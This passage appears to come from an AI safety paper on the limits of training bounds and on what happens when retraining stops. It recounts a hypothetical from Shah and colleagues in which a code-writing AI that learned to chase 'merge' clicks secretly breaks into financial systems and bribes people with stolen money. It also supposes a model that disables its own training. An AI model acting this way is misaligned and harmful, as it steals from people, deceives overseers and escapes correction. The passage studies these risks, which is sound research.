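The argument also requires retraining to continue. If developers stop after a million steps, the bound covers only those steps. A model that then receives a new kind of input can lose up to ρ on every output, with no retraining to correct it. Good behaviour up to that point is reassuring only if later inputs resemble earlier ones or the model behaved well for reasons that will still apply.

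Shah and colleagues give a hypothetical example of what can happen when those reasons no longer apply. Developers train an AI system to write software changes, and people click "merge" on the ones they like. The system learns to pursue those clicks instead of useful software. For a long time, writing useful changes is the best way to get clicks, so its outputs and scores match those of a system with the intended goal. As it becomes more capable and learns how its overseers work, it secretly breaks into financial systems and uses the stolen money to bribe people to click.

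If a model broke in somewhere and stole something, exact utilities would give the break-in a very low score. If the theft was small and reversible, training could still correct the model, unless the model had also disabled its training.
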